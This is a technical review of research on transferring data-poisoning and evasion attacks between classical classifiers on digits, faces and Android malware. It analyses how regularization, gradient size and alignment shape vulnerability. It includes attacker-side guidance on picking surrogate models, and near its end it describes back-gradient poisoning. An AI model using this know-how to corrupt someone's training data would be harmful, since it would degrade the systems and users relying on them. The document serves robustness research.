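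The settings differ between the two tasks:

| Learner | MNIST, weak (H) | MNIST, strong (L) | LFW, weak (H) | LFW, strong (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | $C = 100$ | $C = 0.01$ | $C = 100$ | $C = 0.01$ |
| Logistic regression | $C = 10$ | $C = 0.01$ | $C = 10$ | $C = 0.1$ |
| Ridge | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 100$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 100$ |
| RBF SVM | $C = 100$ | $C = 1$ | $C = 1000$ | $C = 10$ |

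The RBF kernel's $\gamma$ is 0.01 for digits and 0.001 for faces in both the H and L models. On MNIST, the penalty differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two linear SVMs but only by a factor of 10 between the two ridge classifiers.

The attack is gradient ascent on the validation loss. Biggio and colleagues had moved their poison point in small steps of fixed length, whereas Demontis and colleagues search along the gradient for the best step length. The search typically converges after about a hundred steps. They later released the attack in a Python library called SecML. In *Source code for secml.adv.attacks.poisoning.c_attack_poisoning*, Demontis and Biggio copy random training examples, flip their labels and add a little noise, then optimize the points one at a time, by default in a single pass. Each feature has to stay within its bounds, but a point can move any distance inside them.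 The attacker maximizes the same type of loss that the surrogate uses, which is hinge loss for an SVM, logistic loss for logistic regression and squared loss for ridge.

Demontis and colleagues report the results at 5%, 10% and 20% poison as transfer matrices, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. Two more rows give each victim's clean error and its error under a white-box attack. All the victims in a surrogate's row face poison from that surrogate, so comparing the H and L victims within the row holds the attack constant. The attack varies when comparing their white-box errors, because the attacker makes different poison for each victim.

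The matrices have no row for flipped labels without optimization, so they cannot show how much of the damage comes from the initial label flips and how much from moving the points.

### Average damage to each victim

The table below gives the clean error and the mean error over the eight surrogates, in percent. Values for the weakly regularized victim come before the slash, and values for the strongly regularized one come after it. The author of this report calculated the means from the published matrices, rounding halves up.

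| Victim (H / L) | MNIST, clean | MNIST, 5% poison | MNIST, 20% poison | LFW, clean | LFW, 5% poison | LFW, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 4 / 4 | 19 / 6 | 30 / 13 | 14 / 17 | 34 / 20 | 40 / 28 |
| Logistic regression | 4 / 5 | 14 / 7 | 26 / 13 | 13 / 15 | 28 / 22 | 36 / 30 |
| Ridge | 5 / 5 | 10 / 8 | 21 / 17 | 16 / 15 | 31 / 22 | 37 / 29 |
| RBF SVM | 3 / 3 | 6 / 4 | 13 / 5 | 14 / 14 | 25 / 17 | 33 / 26 |

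For every learner, the strongly regularized victim has a lower average error than the weakly regularized one, on both datasets and at both poisoning fractions. On MNIST at 20% poison, error rises by 26 percentage points for the weakly regularized SVM and by about 9 for the strongly regularized one.

#### The cost on clean data

On MNIST, strong regularization raises clean error by at most one percentage point. On LFW, it raises clean error by three points for the linear SVM and two for logistic regression, leaves it unchanged for the RBF SVM, and lowers it by one point for ridge.

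The loss in accuracy is small partly because of the experimental design. Demontis and colleagues deliberately chose settings with similar accuracy and different complexity for their evasion experiments, and the digit settings for poisoning have the same property. The table therefore shows that some strongly regularized models are nearly as accurate as weakly regularized ones on these data, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a victim would lose with a still larger penalty.

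The linear SVM on faces shows the clearest trade-off. Strong regularization adds 3 points of error when there is no attack and removes about 14 under an attack with 5% poison from an average surrogate. If these were the only two possibilities, the strongly regularized SVM would have the lower expected error when the probability of an attack was above about 17%.

#### Differences between learners

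The table does not establish that regularization protects SVMs better than ridge classifiers, because the H and L penalties differ more for the SVMs. On MNIST at 20% poison, the gaps between the H and L averages, before rounding, are about 17 points for the linear SVM, 13 for logistic regression, 7 for the RBF SVM and 5 for ridge. The penalties differ by factors of 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10, respectively.

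On LFW, the penalty changes by a factor of 10,000 for the linear SVM and 100 for each of the other learners. The SVM again has the largest gap, 11 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the others. This match between the change in penalty and the size of the gap is only suggestive, because a factor of 100 does not mean the same thing for different losses. Still, it is enough to explain why ridge seems to benefit so little on MNIST without assuming that its penalty is less effective.

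The first version of the study, *On the Intriguing Connections of Regularization, Input Gradients and Transferability* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), used only linear and RBF SVMs as surrogates. Its victims included logistic regressions with $C = 1$ and $C = 100$. Weakly regularized classifiers were again more vulnerable to white-box poisoning.

#### Exceptions within the averages

The averages combine very different attacks. Each matrix covers eight surrogates and four learners, which gives 32 comparisons between the H and L victims of the same learner under poison from the same surrogate. On MNIST at 20% poison, the H victim has the higher error in 28 comparisons, the L victim in two, and two are ties. On LFW, the H victim has the higher error in 25, the L victim in six, and one is a tie.

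All eleven exceptions, including ties, involve a strongly regularized surrogate. On LFW, poison made on the strongly regularized SVM raises the weakly regularized SVM's error from 14% to 23% and the strongly regularized SVM's error from 17% to 30%. The strongly regularized SVM therefore has both a higher clean error and a larger increase under poisoning.

The benefit of regularizing the victim depends on how strongly the surrogate is regularized, which is clearer when the surrogates are split into four weakly and four strongly regularized ones. On LFW at 20% poison, strong regularization lowers the victim's average error by 10 to 21 points when the surrogates are weakly regularized. When they are strongly regularized, it lowers the error of linear victims by only 2 or 3 points and raises that of the RBF SVM by 2.5. On MNIST, the corresponding reductions are 7 to 26 points with weakly regularized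 surrogates and, for linear victims, 2 to 9 points with strongly regularized ones. Against strongly regularized surrogates, the RBF SVM again does slightly worse with strong regularization than with weak.

Much of the average protection therefore comes from cases where the attacker chose a surrogate unlike the victim. This is consistent with the formula $\varepsilon SR$, because a similar surrogate can have a higher alignment $R$.

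On MNIST, the weakly regularized RBF victim's average error of 13% depends heavily on a single surrogate, the weakly regularized RBF SVM, whose poison gives an error of 42%. Over the other seven surrogates, the average is 8% for this victim and 6% for the strongly regularized one. Poison from linear surrogates often fails against both RBF victims, so most of the row-by-row comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of regularization.

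### Erosion as the poisoning fraction grows

In the two-feature ridge example, the strongly regularized model lost its advantage as copies of the poison point accumulated. White-box attacks on MNIST give a similar result for two of the four learners. The table shows test errors in percent.

| Victim (H / L) | 5% poison | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30 / 6 | 33 / 7 | 34 / 9 |
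| Logistic regression | 24 / 9 | 27 / 15 | 31 / 28 |
| Ridge | 15 / 12 | 21 / 18 | 32 / 32 |
| RBF SVM | 21 / 5 | 28 / 7 | 37 / 14 |

At 5% poison, the strongly regularized logistic regression has an error of 9%, compared with 24% for the weakly regularized one. At 20% poison, the errors are 28% and 31%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 3. Most of the damage to the weakly regularized model had already occurred at 5% poison.

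This resembles the ridge example. A strongly regularized learner limits the influence of each point, but an attacker with 125 points can combine many small influences. The resemblance does not prove this mechanism, because test errors do not show which directions the weights moved in.

The errors of the two ridge victims start only 3 points apart and both end at 32%. They rise almost in parallel, as expected when the penalties differ only by a factor of 10. By contrast, the gap between the linear SVMs stays at about 25 points, and the gap between the RBF SVMs widens from 16 to 23.

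The learners split the same way under white-box attacks on LFW. As the poison increases from 5% to 20%, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1 for logistic regression and from 8 to 5 for ridge, but grows from 8 to 14 for the linear SVM and from 16 to 18 for the RBF SVM.

On MNIST, transferred poison damages the strongly regularized linear SVM less than the other linear SVM. Averaged over surrogates, the gap grows slightly, from 14 points at 5% poison to 17 at 20%, but the relative protection declines. The strongly regularized SVM's error rises about a tenth as much as the other's at 5% poison and about a third as much at 20%.

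The decline is steeper for the most damaging poison, the points made on the strongly regularized logistic regression. At poisoning fractions of 5%, 10% and 20%, they raise the error of the strongly regularized SVM to 7%, 10% and 26%, and that of the other SVM to 16%, 28% and 40%. Measured from the clean error of 4%, the strongly regularized SVM's increase is a quarter of the other's at 5% and 10% poisoning, and about three-fifths at 20%.

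### The weak attack on the strongly regularized SVM

These figures conflict with the white-box result for the same victim. At 20% poison on MNIST, an attacker with full knowledge of the strongly regularized SVM raises its error only to 9%, while an attacker who has never seen the SVM raises its error to 26% by tuning the poison on a strongly regularized logistic regression.

An attacker who knows the victim can always submit the poison made on the logistic model, so full knowledge cannot make the best possible attack worse. The worst case is therefore at least 26%, and the white-box figure of 9% measures how well one optimization procedure performed. That figure is far below the damage the victim can suffer, although Demontis and colleagues describe white-box tests as empirical upper bounds on the damage.

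Like the logistic surrogate, other surrogates produce poison that raises the strongly regularized SVM's error above the 9% caused by its own poison. The error is 23% with poison from the strongly regularized ridge classifier, 14% from the weakly regularized ridge classifier, and 11% from the strongly regularized RBF SVM. The poison made on the strongly regularized SVM is also weak against other victims. It raises the weakly regularized SVM's error to only 10%, whereas poison from the logistic surrogate raises it to 40%. If the strongly regularized SVM's robustness fully explained the 9%, the same poison should have done more harm to a fragile victim.

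On MNIST at 20% poison, an attack transferred from at least one surrogate causes more error than the white-box attack for five of the eight victims. The best transferred attack causes nearly 3 times the white-box error for the strongly regularized SVM, and at most about 1.2 times for the other four.

#### Possible causes

Demontis and colleagues observe that poisoning points transferred from a surrogate sometimes do more damage than a white-box attack. They suggest that a smoother surrogate can help gradient ascent reach a better local maximum of the victim's loss. In their survey, Cinà and colleagues make the same point about smoother objective functions. This explanation would fit a logistic surrogate attacking an SVM, since the logistic loss is smooth while the hinge loss has a kink.

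The SVM attack stalls if the poison point stops being a support vector, as Biggio and colleagues noted. Biggio and Demontis's released code, *CAttackPoisoningSVM*, returns a gradient of zero in that case. The code also ignores validation examples with no hinge loss, even though the attacker would like to turn some of these into errors. Logistic loss is never exactly zero, so every validation example contributes to the attack on a logistic surrogate.

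Stalling at the start is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the attack did move the poison digits made on strongly regularized SVMs. In sample images, these digits differ visibly from the originals, and by more than the digits made on weakly regularized SVMs. The experiments do not separate the remaining causes.

#### The strongest observed attack

A fairer estimate of each victim's vulnerability takes the highest error from any of the nine attacks against it, the eight transferred and the one white-box. The author's calculation from the matrices gives these errors in percent:

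| Victim (H / L) | MNIST, 5% poison | MNIST, 20% poison | LFW, 5% poison | LFW, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 30 / 7 | 41 / 26 | 44 / 23 | 47 / 41 |
| Logistic regression | 25 / 9 | 37 / 28 | 42 / 32 | 45 / 43 |
| Ridge | 16 / 12 | 34 / 32 | 43 / 32 | 47 / 42 |
| RBF SVM | 21 / 5 | 42 / 14 | 35 / 20 | 46 / 39 |

On MNIST at 20% poison, the gap between the linear SVMs is 15 points, down from 25 in the white-box comparison. Strong regularization still helps, but about two-fifths of its apparent benefit in the white-box comparison came from the difference in how well the attacks worked.

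In the table, the gap shrinks between 5% and 20% poison in seven of the eight cases, including both linear SVMs and the RBF SVMs on faces. The gaps for these SVMs widened under white-box attack, at least partly because the attacks on the strongly regularized versions were weak. On LFW at 20% poison, for example, the white-box attack raises the strongly regularized RBF SVM's error to 28%, but poison from the strongly regularized logistic regression raises it to 39%.

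On LFW there is also a limit to how much the victims can differ. A classifier that always answers that the photograph shows one of the other five people has an error of about 41%. At 20% poison, the strongest attacks leave every victim close to that rate or above it. A difference between 47% and 41% has little practical value, because neither classifier does better than giving the same answer every time.

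The exception is the RBF SVM on MNIST, where the gap grows from 16 points to 28. No surrogate does better than the white-box attack against the strongly regularized version, and the linear surrogates leave its error at 4% or 5%. This model may be robust, or the attacks tested on it may have been weak. Poison made on it is also fairly weak against the other victims, so a better attack might raise its error above the white-box figure of 14%.

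An attack that doesn't use the victim avoids part of this difficulty, because it involves no optimization against the victim that could fail. The density-based method of Cinà and colleagues is such an attack. Besides the pairs of digits, they tested it on linear SVMs and logistic regressions trained on 300 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and on SVMs trained to tell three digits apart. The victims with $C = 100$ lost more accuracy than those with $C = 1$ on these tasks too. This supports the advantage of regularization without relying on the victim's gradient, although $C = 1$ is much weaker regularization than the $C = 0.01$ that Demontis and colleagues used.

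### Significance tests for victims

Demontis and colleagues tested the difference between H and L victims only under white-box attack, and for poisoning only at a 5% fraction. For each learner, they counted the splits in which the weakly regularized victim had the higher error. If regularization made no difference, this count would follow the same distribution as the number of heads in ten fair coin tosses, and a two-sided binomial test gives the probability of a count at least as lopsided.

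| Learner | MNIST, 5% poison | LFW, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | $p < 0.01$ | $p < 0.01$ |
| Logistic regression | $p < 0.01$ | $p = 0.10$ |
| Ridge | $p = 0.02$ | $p = 0.02$ |
| RBF SVM | $p < 0.01$ | $p < 0.01$ |

With ten splits, ten wins give $p = 0.002$, nine give 0.02 and eight give 0.11. The entries below 0.01 therefore mean that the weakly regularized victim did worse in every split. The value of 0.10 for logistic regression on LFW probably means eight wins out of ten, which is not significant at the 0.05 level.

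The average errors in that case are 37% and 31%, so the lack of significance does not show that the two victims are equally robust. Because the test counts only wins and not the size of each difference, it can miss a real effect with ten splits. Running eight separate tests also raises the chance of at least one false positive. Dividing the significance threshold by eight to correct for this leaves five significant results, which include neither ridge result.

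The $p$-values from the LFW tests also probably overstate the strength of the evidence, because the binomial test treats the splits as independent. Each split uses at least 900 of the 1,288 images, so any two splits share many of them.

The misleading white-box figures matter less here than at 20% poison. On MNIST at 5% poison, the strongest attack on the strongly regularized SVM produces 7% error, close to the white-box error of 6%. On LFW, the white-box error mainly understates the damage to the weakly regularized SVM. It is 27%, while poison from the weakly regularized ridge classifier produces 44% error, so a better white-box attack would probably have widened the gap between the weakly and strongly regularized SVMs.

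The study's tests at 20% poison compare surrogates using results averaged over victims. They do not test whether transferred poison harms strongly regularized victims less, or whether the small white-box gaps at 20% are real. Comparing the H and L victims on each split, under the same surrogate's poison, could test the first question, but the published matrices contain only means over the ten splits.

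## Poisoning and evasion transfer measured with the same three quantities

In the poisoning matrices, strongly regularized victims are usually harmed less, and every exception involves a strongly regularized surrogate. Demontis and colleagues proposed explaining such patterns with gradient size ($S$), gradient alignment ($R$) and loss variability ($V$). They measured all three for both poisoning and evasion. The theory fits evasion better because the victim does not retrain.

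### The evasion experiments

The first evasion task uses the same two MNIST digits as the poisoning experiments, 8 and 9, but far more images. Each victim trains on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. The attacker then alters 1,000 test images, moving each by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, which ranges from 0 to 5. The attack uses the whole distance to push the score as far as possible to the wrong side, rather than stopping once the image crosses the decision boundary, because confidently misclassified inputs transfer better.

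The attacker maximizes $-y f(x)$, the negative of the score for the correct class. For a linear victim, the gradient of this objective is the same at every $x$, so the linear approximation behind $S$ and $R$ is exact until a pixel reaches its limit.

The second task uses Drebin, a dataset of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Each app is represented by yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or has a suspicious web address in its code. Demontis and colleagues kept the 5,000 most informative features and trained the models on 30,000 apps. The attacker may add up to 30 features to a malicious app but may not remove any, because that could break the app. An attack's success is the share of malicious apps the detector misses when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate apps.

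The SVMs have the same settings as in the poisoning experiments on digits. Logistic regression has $C = 10$ (H) and $C = 1$ (L), and ridge has $\alpha = 1$ (H) and $\alpha = 10$ (L). The fifth learner is a small neural network, with and without weight decay (a penalty on its squared weights). The table gives white-box error in percent, with the weakly regularized victim first.

| Victim (H / L) | MNIST, distance 1 | MNIST, distance 2 | Drebin, 5 features | Drebin, 30 features |
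|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96 / 19 | 100 / 79 | 98 / 27 | 100 / 95 |
| Logistic regression | 89 / 60 | 100 / 98 | 84 / 57 | 100 / 100 |
| Ridge | 100 / 83 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 34 | 100 / 100 |
| RBF SVM | 17 / 10 | 81 / 66 | 49 / 17 | 91 / 75 |
| Neural network | 31 / 21 | 90 / 73 | 57 / 35 | 100 / 97 |

Without an attack, all these victims have an error of 1% to 3% on digits and miss 5% to 13% of malicious apps. At the smaller budgets, regularization helps every learner, and the weakly regularized victim does worse in all ten repetitions. This advantage fades as the budget grows, and at distance 5 every digit victim misclassifies every image. The advantage fades similarly for several victims when the poisoning fraction rises.

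### Gradient size

Demontis and colleagues measured $S$ by computing the victim's gradient at unmodified attack points and averaging its norm over the points and the repetitions. For poisoning, these points are mislabelled examples that the attacker has not yet moved.

In both attacks, the strongly regularized version of each learner has the smaller $S$ and the lower white-box error. For the RBF SVMs under evasion on digits, $S$ is 0.16 with weak and 0.08 with strong regularization, according to Demontis and colleagues' conference slides. When they raised the weight decay of a neural network trained on the same digits, $S$ and the error under evasion both fell.

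The ranking by $S$ does not hold between different learners. Under evasion, the weakly regularized logistic regression has the largest $S$ of all the digit victims, yet the weakly regularized SVM and ridge classifier make more errors. Doubling every weight and the intercept of a linear classifier doubles the gradient of its score without changing any decision, so it is unsurprising that values of $S$ are not comparable across losses.

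Even within one learner, this is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because each learner contributes two models to the comparison and any property that changes with regularization would separate them as well as $S$ does. For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues compared $S$ with the error at 5% poison, where the order agrees for all four learners. But the size of the gradient before any poison has moved cannot explain why the two ridge victims' errors on digits converge by 20% poison.

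### Gradient alignment

$R$ depends on both the surrogate and the victim, so Demontis and colleagues computed it for every pair, again at unmodified points, and compared it with two outcomes. The first is how similar the perturbation made on the surrogate is to the one a white-box attacker would make on the victim. The second is the transferred error divided by the white-box error, which is closer to what $R$ should predict. The table gives the Pearson correlation between $R$ and each outcome.

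| Attack | $R$ and similarity of perturbations | $R$ and error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, MNIST | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Evasion, Drebin | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Poisoning, MNIST | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Poisoning, LFW | 0.45 | 0.31 |

A linear fit on $R$ accounts for 83% of the variation in the error ratio when the correlation is 0.91, 48% when it is 0.69, and 10% when it is 0.31. The poisoning correlations are statistically significant ($p = 0.01$), but an attacker can learn little from $R$ about which poison will transfer.

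Some of the decline is unrelated to poisoning. On Drebin, the budget is a number of features rather than a Euclidean distance, so the cosine is no longer the exact ratio the theory requires. In poisoning, the lack of a distance limit and the harm from the initial wrong labels weaken the link further.

The error ratio also measures poisoning transfer poorly, because it includes errors that the victim would make anyway. At 10% poison on digits, the strongly regularized SVM has a clean error of 4% and a white-box error of 7%. Harmless poison would give a ratio of 0.57 against this victim, but only 0.12 against the weakly regularized SVM, whose white-box error is 33%. For harmless evasion perturbations at distance 1, the corresponding ratios would be 0.11 and 0.03. A ratio of error increases would remove this distortion, but its denominator would be very small for the most robust victims.

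#### Why regularized victims are easier to imitate

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input lies along the weight vector, so in evasion $R$ for two linear classifiers is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. Two weakly regularized SVMs trained on different digits have $R = 0.14$, so their weight vectors are 82 degrees apart, although both classify 97% of clean images correctly. Two strongly regularized SVMs have $R = 0.88$, an angle of 28 degrees.

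A strongly regularized victim thus has a smaller $S$, which protects it, but a higher $R$ with most surrogates, which makes it more vulnerable. Averaged over the ten surrogates, $R$ is 0.24 for the weakly regularized SVM and 0.61 for the strongly regularized one. At distance 1, the white-box error is 96% for the weakly regularized SVM and 19% for the strongly regularized one. Under transferred evasion, their average errors are 18% and 9%. The strongly regularized SVM is still safer, but an attacker who has to work from a surrogate cannot exploit most of the weakly regularized one's weakness.

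In deep networks, weaker regularization can instead make the victim more robust to transferred attacks. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, attacked image classifiers with evasion examples made on ten networks they had trained with default settings. Their best-protected victims were groups of three to seven networks, each trained on a different part of the data, that average their outputs. Cutting the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000002 raised the share of predictions that survived the attack from about 42% to 65%, while clean accuracy fell from about 88% to 77%. Stronger weight decay tended to help against attacks that query the victim directly rather than use a surrogate.

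Zimmer and Karame explain the first result by the alignment between surrogate and victim. In their bound on transfer, as in $\varepsilon S R$, a less smooth victim is easier to fool if alignment stays fixed, so their explanation works only if alignment falls enough to outweigh that effect. Their victims are also very different from the linear classifiers discussed here, and they study evasion rather than poisoning.

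### Loss variability

Demontis and colleagues estimated $V$ from ten training samples per surrogate. In evasion, as they expected, weakly regularized surrogates have a higher $V$ than strongly regularized ones of the same learner, and they transfer worse.

In poisoning, the values of $V$ lie between roughly 0.00001 and 0.0001, far below those for evasion on Drebin, which lie around 0.01 to 0.1. The difference is much smaller on digits, where evasion values run from about 0.00001 to 0.001 and overlap with those for poisoning. The comparison is loose because the evasion loss is computed on one altered image, whereas the poisoning loss covers a whole validation set, and pooling many examples evens out chance differences between training samples.

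The matrices offer a more direct check than comparing $V$ across attacks. If a surrogate has the same learner and settings as the victim, only its training sample differs, so any shortfall from the white-box error comes from that sample. For weakly regularized SVMs under evasion at distance 1, the white-box attack causes 96% error and the attack from the matching surrogate causes 9%. For poisoning at 5% on digits, the matching surrogate comes within two percentage points of the white-box error for all eight victims. This assumes that the poisoning surrogates also had their own training samples, as the study's description of the attacker implies. The poisoning result supports Demontis and colleagues' view that the poisoning objective is stable for most classifiers.

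They conclude that lowering $V$ matters less for a poisoner than finding a well-aligned surrogate. The claim about $V$ is well supported, but the claim about alignment fits poorly with their own correlations, in which alignment predicts the success of poisoning much less well than that of evasion.

Among SVM surrogates for poisoning on digits, higher $V$ was even associated with better transfer. This does not show that variability helps transfer. The strongly regularized surrogates have lower $V$, but the attack on them is also weak, which could produce the same pattern whatever $V$ was.

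### The surrogate's regularization in evasion

The next table gives each surrogate's mean transferred error in percent, with the weakly regularized surrogate first. The means are the published averages over all victims, which include neural networks and random forests.

| Surrogate (H / L) | Evasion, MNIST, distance 2 | Evasion, Drebin, 30 features | Poisoning, MNIST, 20% | Poisoning, LFW, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
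| Linear SVM | 22 / 69 | 43 / 62 | 11 / 6 | 25 / 26 |
| Logistic regression | 31 / 51 | 53 / 64 | 13 / 17 | 35 / 38 |
| Ridge | 21 / 43 | 25 / 44 | 15 / 17 | 34 / 34 |
| RBF SVM | 57 / 68 | 51 / 62 | 13 / 10 | 29 / 28 |
| Neural network | 56 / 66 | 58 / 62 | not tested | not tested |

For evasion, the strongly regularized surrogate is better in every row, even against weakly regularized victims, and the differences are statistically significant for every learner on both datasets. On digits at distance 2, a weakly regularized SVM has an error of 80% when the surrogate is a strongly regularized SVM, but only 27% when the surrogate is an SVM with the same regularization as the victim.

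The alignments suggest why. Suppose that each model's gradient consists of a signal shared by all models of one learner and some noise from its own training sample, and that the noise in separate models is unrelated. The alignment between an H and an L model should then be the geometric mean of the alignments within each kind:

$$R_{HL} \approx \sqrt{R_{HH}\, R_{LL}}.$$

The author's calculation from the published alignments for digits gives the following.

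| Learner | $R_{HH}$ | $R_{LL}$ | Predicted $R_{HL}$ | Measured, H surrogate / L surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.35 |
| Ridge | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.27 |
| RBF SVM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Neural network | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

The fit is close for such a crude model. On these digits, weak regularization mostly adds noise that would not recur with another training sample. Exploiting the surrogate's noise does not help an attack transfer, so the least noisy surrogate works best against either kind of victim.

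On Drebin, the same formula fails for the linear SVMs. It predicts 0.38, but the measured values are 0.17 and 0.13, so the H and L models there must also differ in their signal. Attacks can then transfer better when the surrogate's regularization matches the victim's. With five added features, the weakly regularized SVM misses 55% of malicious apps when the surrogate is also weakly regularized and 49% when the surrogate is strongly regularized. For the weakly regularized ridge victim, the figures are 50% and 44%.

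Strongly regularized surrogates also work well with little data. With 1,180 training images instead of 5,900, the strongly regularized SVM's mean transferred error at distance 2 falls only from 69% to 64%. The weakly regularized SVM and logistic regression become better surrogates with less data, as their mean transferred errors rise from 22% to 41% and from 31% to 51%, respectively. One possible reason is that, with $C$ fixed, using a fifth of the data makes the penalty five times as large relative to the average loss. However, attacks from both versions of ridge transfer slightly worse with less data.

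In deep networks, smoother surrogates do not always produce attacks that transfer better. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied surrogates trained on evasion examples, a defence called adversarial training. Training on examples with small perturbations made the surrogates better for evasion, but large perturbations made them worse. The surrogates kept getting smoother as the perturbations grew, but their gradients became less similar to those of ordinary victims. Zhang and colleagues therefore say their results partly conflict with the 2019 rule. In the terms used above, a training method can reduce the noise and still harm transfer if it also changes the signal.

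### Matching the victim in poisoning

Demontis and colleagues report that the best surrogates for poisoning match the victim's complexity, and Cinà and colleagues repeat this in their survey as a general finding. The one exception Demontis and colleagues mention is that strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates seem to transfer better to linear classifiers.

In the matrices, the surrogate that does the most damage to each of the eight linear and kernel victims usually has the same level of regularization, H or L, as the victim, whatever learner the surrogate uses. At 5% poison, this is true for all eight victims on LFW and for seven on MNIST, where the eighth is a tie. At 20%, it is true for seven on LFW but only five on MNIST. The rule therefore works well for small amounts of poison and less well for large ones.

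All the failures concern weakly regularized victims. At 20% poison on digits, the two most damaging surrogates for every linear victim, H or L, are the strongly regularized logistic regression and the strongly regularized ridge classifier:

| Victim | Error from the surrogate with the victim's own learner and setting | Error from L logistic | Error from L ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, H | 29% | 40% | 41% |
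| Linear SVM, L | 9% | 26% | 23% |
| Logistic regression, H | 32% | 37% | 37% |
| Logistic regression, L | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| Ridge, H | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| Ridge, L | 30% | 31% | 30% |

Matching the surrogate's regularization to the victim's matters mainly when the victim is strongly regularized. Poison from the weakly regularized logistic regression leaves the strongly regularized one at 8% error, compared with 26% for poison from a matched surrogate. The weakly regularized victim has a higher error with poison from the strongly regularized surrogate (37%) than with poison from a matched one (32%).

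The two-feature ridge example does not predict this asymmetry, since a matched surrogate was best against both victims there. The asymmetry could arise because attacks reach better local maxima on smoother surrogates.

On digits, each RBF SVM victim is harmed most by a surrogate with the same learner and setting. The strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates, which do great damage to linear victims, barely affect either RBF SVM. On faces, the strongly regularized RBF victim is harmed most by the strongly regularized logistic surrogate, with 39% error compared with 29% from a surrogate that matches its own learner and setting. The smaller $\gamma$ used on faces may make the classifier behave more like a linear one.

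The matching rule probably stems in part from the surrogates first tested. Demontis and colleagues already stated the rule in the first version of the study, where all the poisoning surrogates were linear or RBF SVMs. In the 2019 matrices, matching still works best for every SVM victim, on both datasets and at every poisoning fraction, if one compares only surrogates that use the same learner as the victim. The exceptions appeared when logistic and ridge surrogates were added. The strongly regularized SVMs that make mismatched surrogates look so poor are the models on which the attack works badly.

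Significance tests on digits also show that whether a weakly or strongly regularized surrogate transfers better depends on the learner. At 20% poison, the weakly regularized surrogate has the higher mean transferred error for both kinds of SVM, and the strongly regularized one has the higher error for logistic regression and ridge. Each difference is significant ($p < 0.01$). On faces, none of the four differences is significant, with $p$-values from 0.11 to 0.75. Demontis and colleagues think this is probably because the training sets are small.

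They advise a poisoner to estimate how strongly the victim is regularized, using published techniques for estimating hyperparameters, and to train a surrogate to match. An attacker who cannot do that can reasonably default to a strongly regularized logistic regression as the surrogate. At 20% poison, it has the highest mean transferred error on faces and ties for the highest on digits. Its main weakness is that it barely affects RBF victims on digits.

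### Differences between the two sets of experiments

The nature of the two attacks may not fully explain why evasion calls for a strongly regularized surrogate and poisoning for a matched one, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Only the digits dataset appears in both, and the models trained on it differ more than their labels suggest. The table compares the experiments' settings, with the penalty measured relative to the average loss per training example.

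| Model | Evasion, 5,900 images | Poisoning, 500 images | Relative penalty in poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, L | $C = 0.01$ | $C = 0.01$ | 12 times as large |
| Logistic regression, H | $C = 10$ | $C = 10$ | 12 times as large |
| Logistic regression, L | $C = 1$ | $C = 0.01$ | 1,180 times as large |
| Ridge, H | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ | 118 times as large |
| Ridge, L | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 100$ | 118 times as large |

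The weakly regularized logistic regression in the poisoning experiments has $\lambda = 0.0002$, slightly more than the 0.00017 of the strongly regularized one in the evasion experiments. For ridge, the H model in poisoning has a relative penalty 12 times as large as the L model in evasion. For these two learners, the evasion experiments therefore compare surrogates with very small and small penalties, while the poisoning experiments compare surrogates with small and large ones. For either attack, increasing the penalty could stop improving surrogates somewhere in that range. Running both attacks on the same models, with the same training sets and several penalties, would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the settings.

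## Neural network and random forest victims

Complexity can be used to rank two settings of one learner by their vulnerability to poisoning, but not to rank different learners. On MNIST digits, the poison that gives a weakly regularized linear SVM an average error of 30% gives a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons an error of only about 8%, even though the network has nearly 200,000 weights and the linear classifier has 784. It is less clear whether networks and forests resist poisoning, or whether the attackers in these experiments used poison that was unsuited to them.

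### Transfer between linear models and a small network

Muñoz-González and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of poisoning transfer between learning algorithms, using two security datasets. Spambase has 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with 54 yes-or-no features for the presence of particular words. The Ransomware dataset has 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless applications, with 400 yes-or-no features for actions such as system calls and changes to files.

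The learners were logistic regression, a network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and Adaline, a linear classifier that minimizes squared error as ridge does. Each of ten random splits had 100 training examples and 400 validation examples, with the rest left for testing. The attacker copied training examples, flipped their labels and optimized up to 20 of them, for a poisoning fraction of up to 17%.

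Attacking the network required a new way to compute the poisoning gradient. The exact formula assumes that training has converged, which is hard to achieve precisely enough in a network. It also involves a Hessian, which has about 200 billion entries for a network with 450,000 weights. Back-gradient optimization avoids both problems. The attacker trains the model for a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, then goes through them in reverse, adding up the effects that a small change in the poison point would have had on each step. Undoing a step recovers the earlier weights, so the attacker need not store them. The attack used 200 steps for the network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline.

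On Spambase, white-box attacks with 15% poison raised error to as much as 30% for the linear models and 25% for the neural network. On Ransomware, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models.

In the transfer tests, poison made on either linear model did very similar damage to the other. This poison harmed the network less, though still noticeably. Poison made on the network did much less damage to the linear models.

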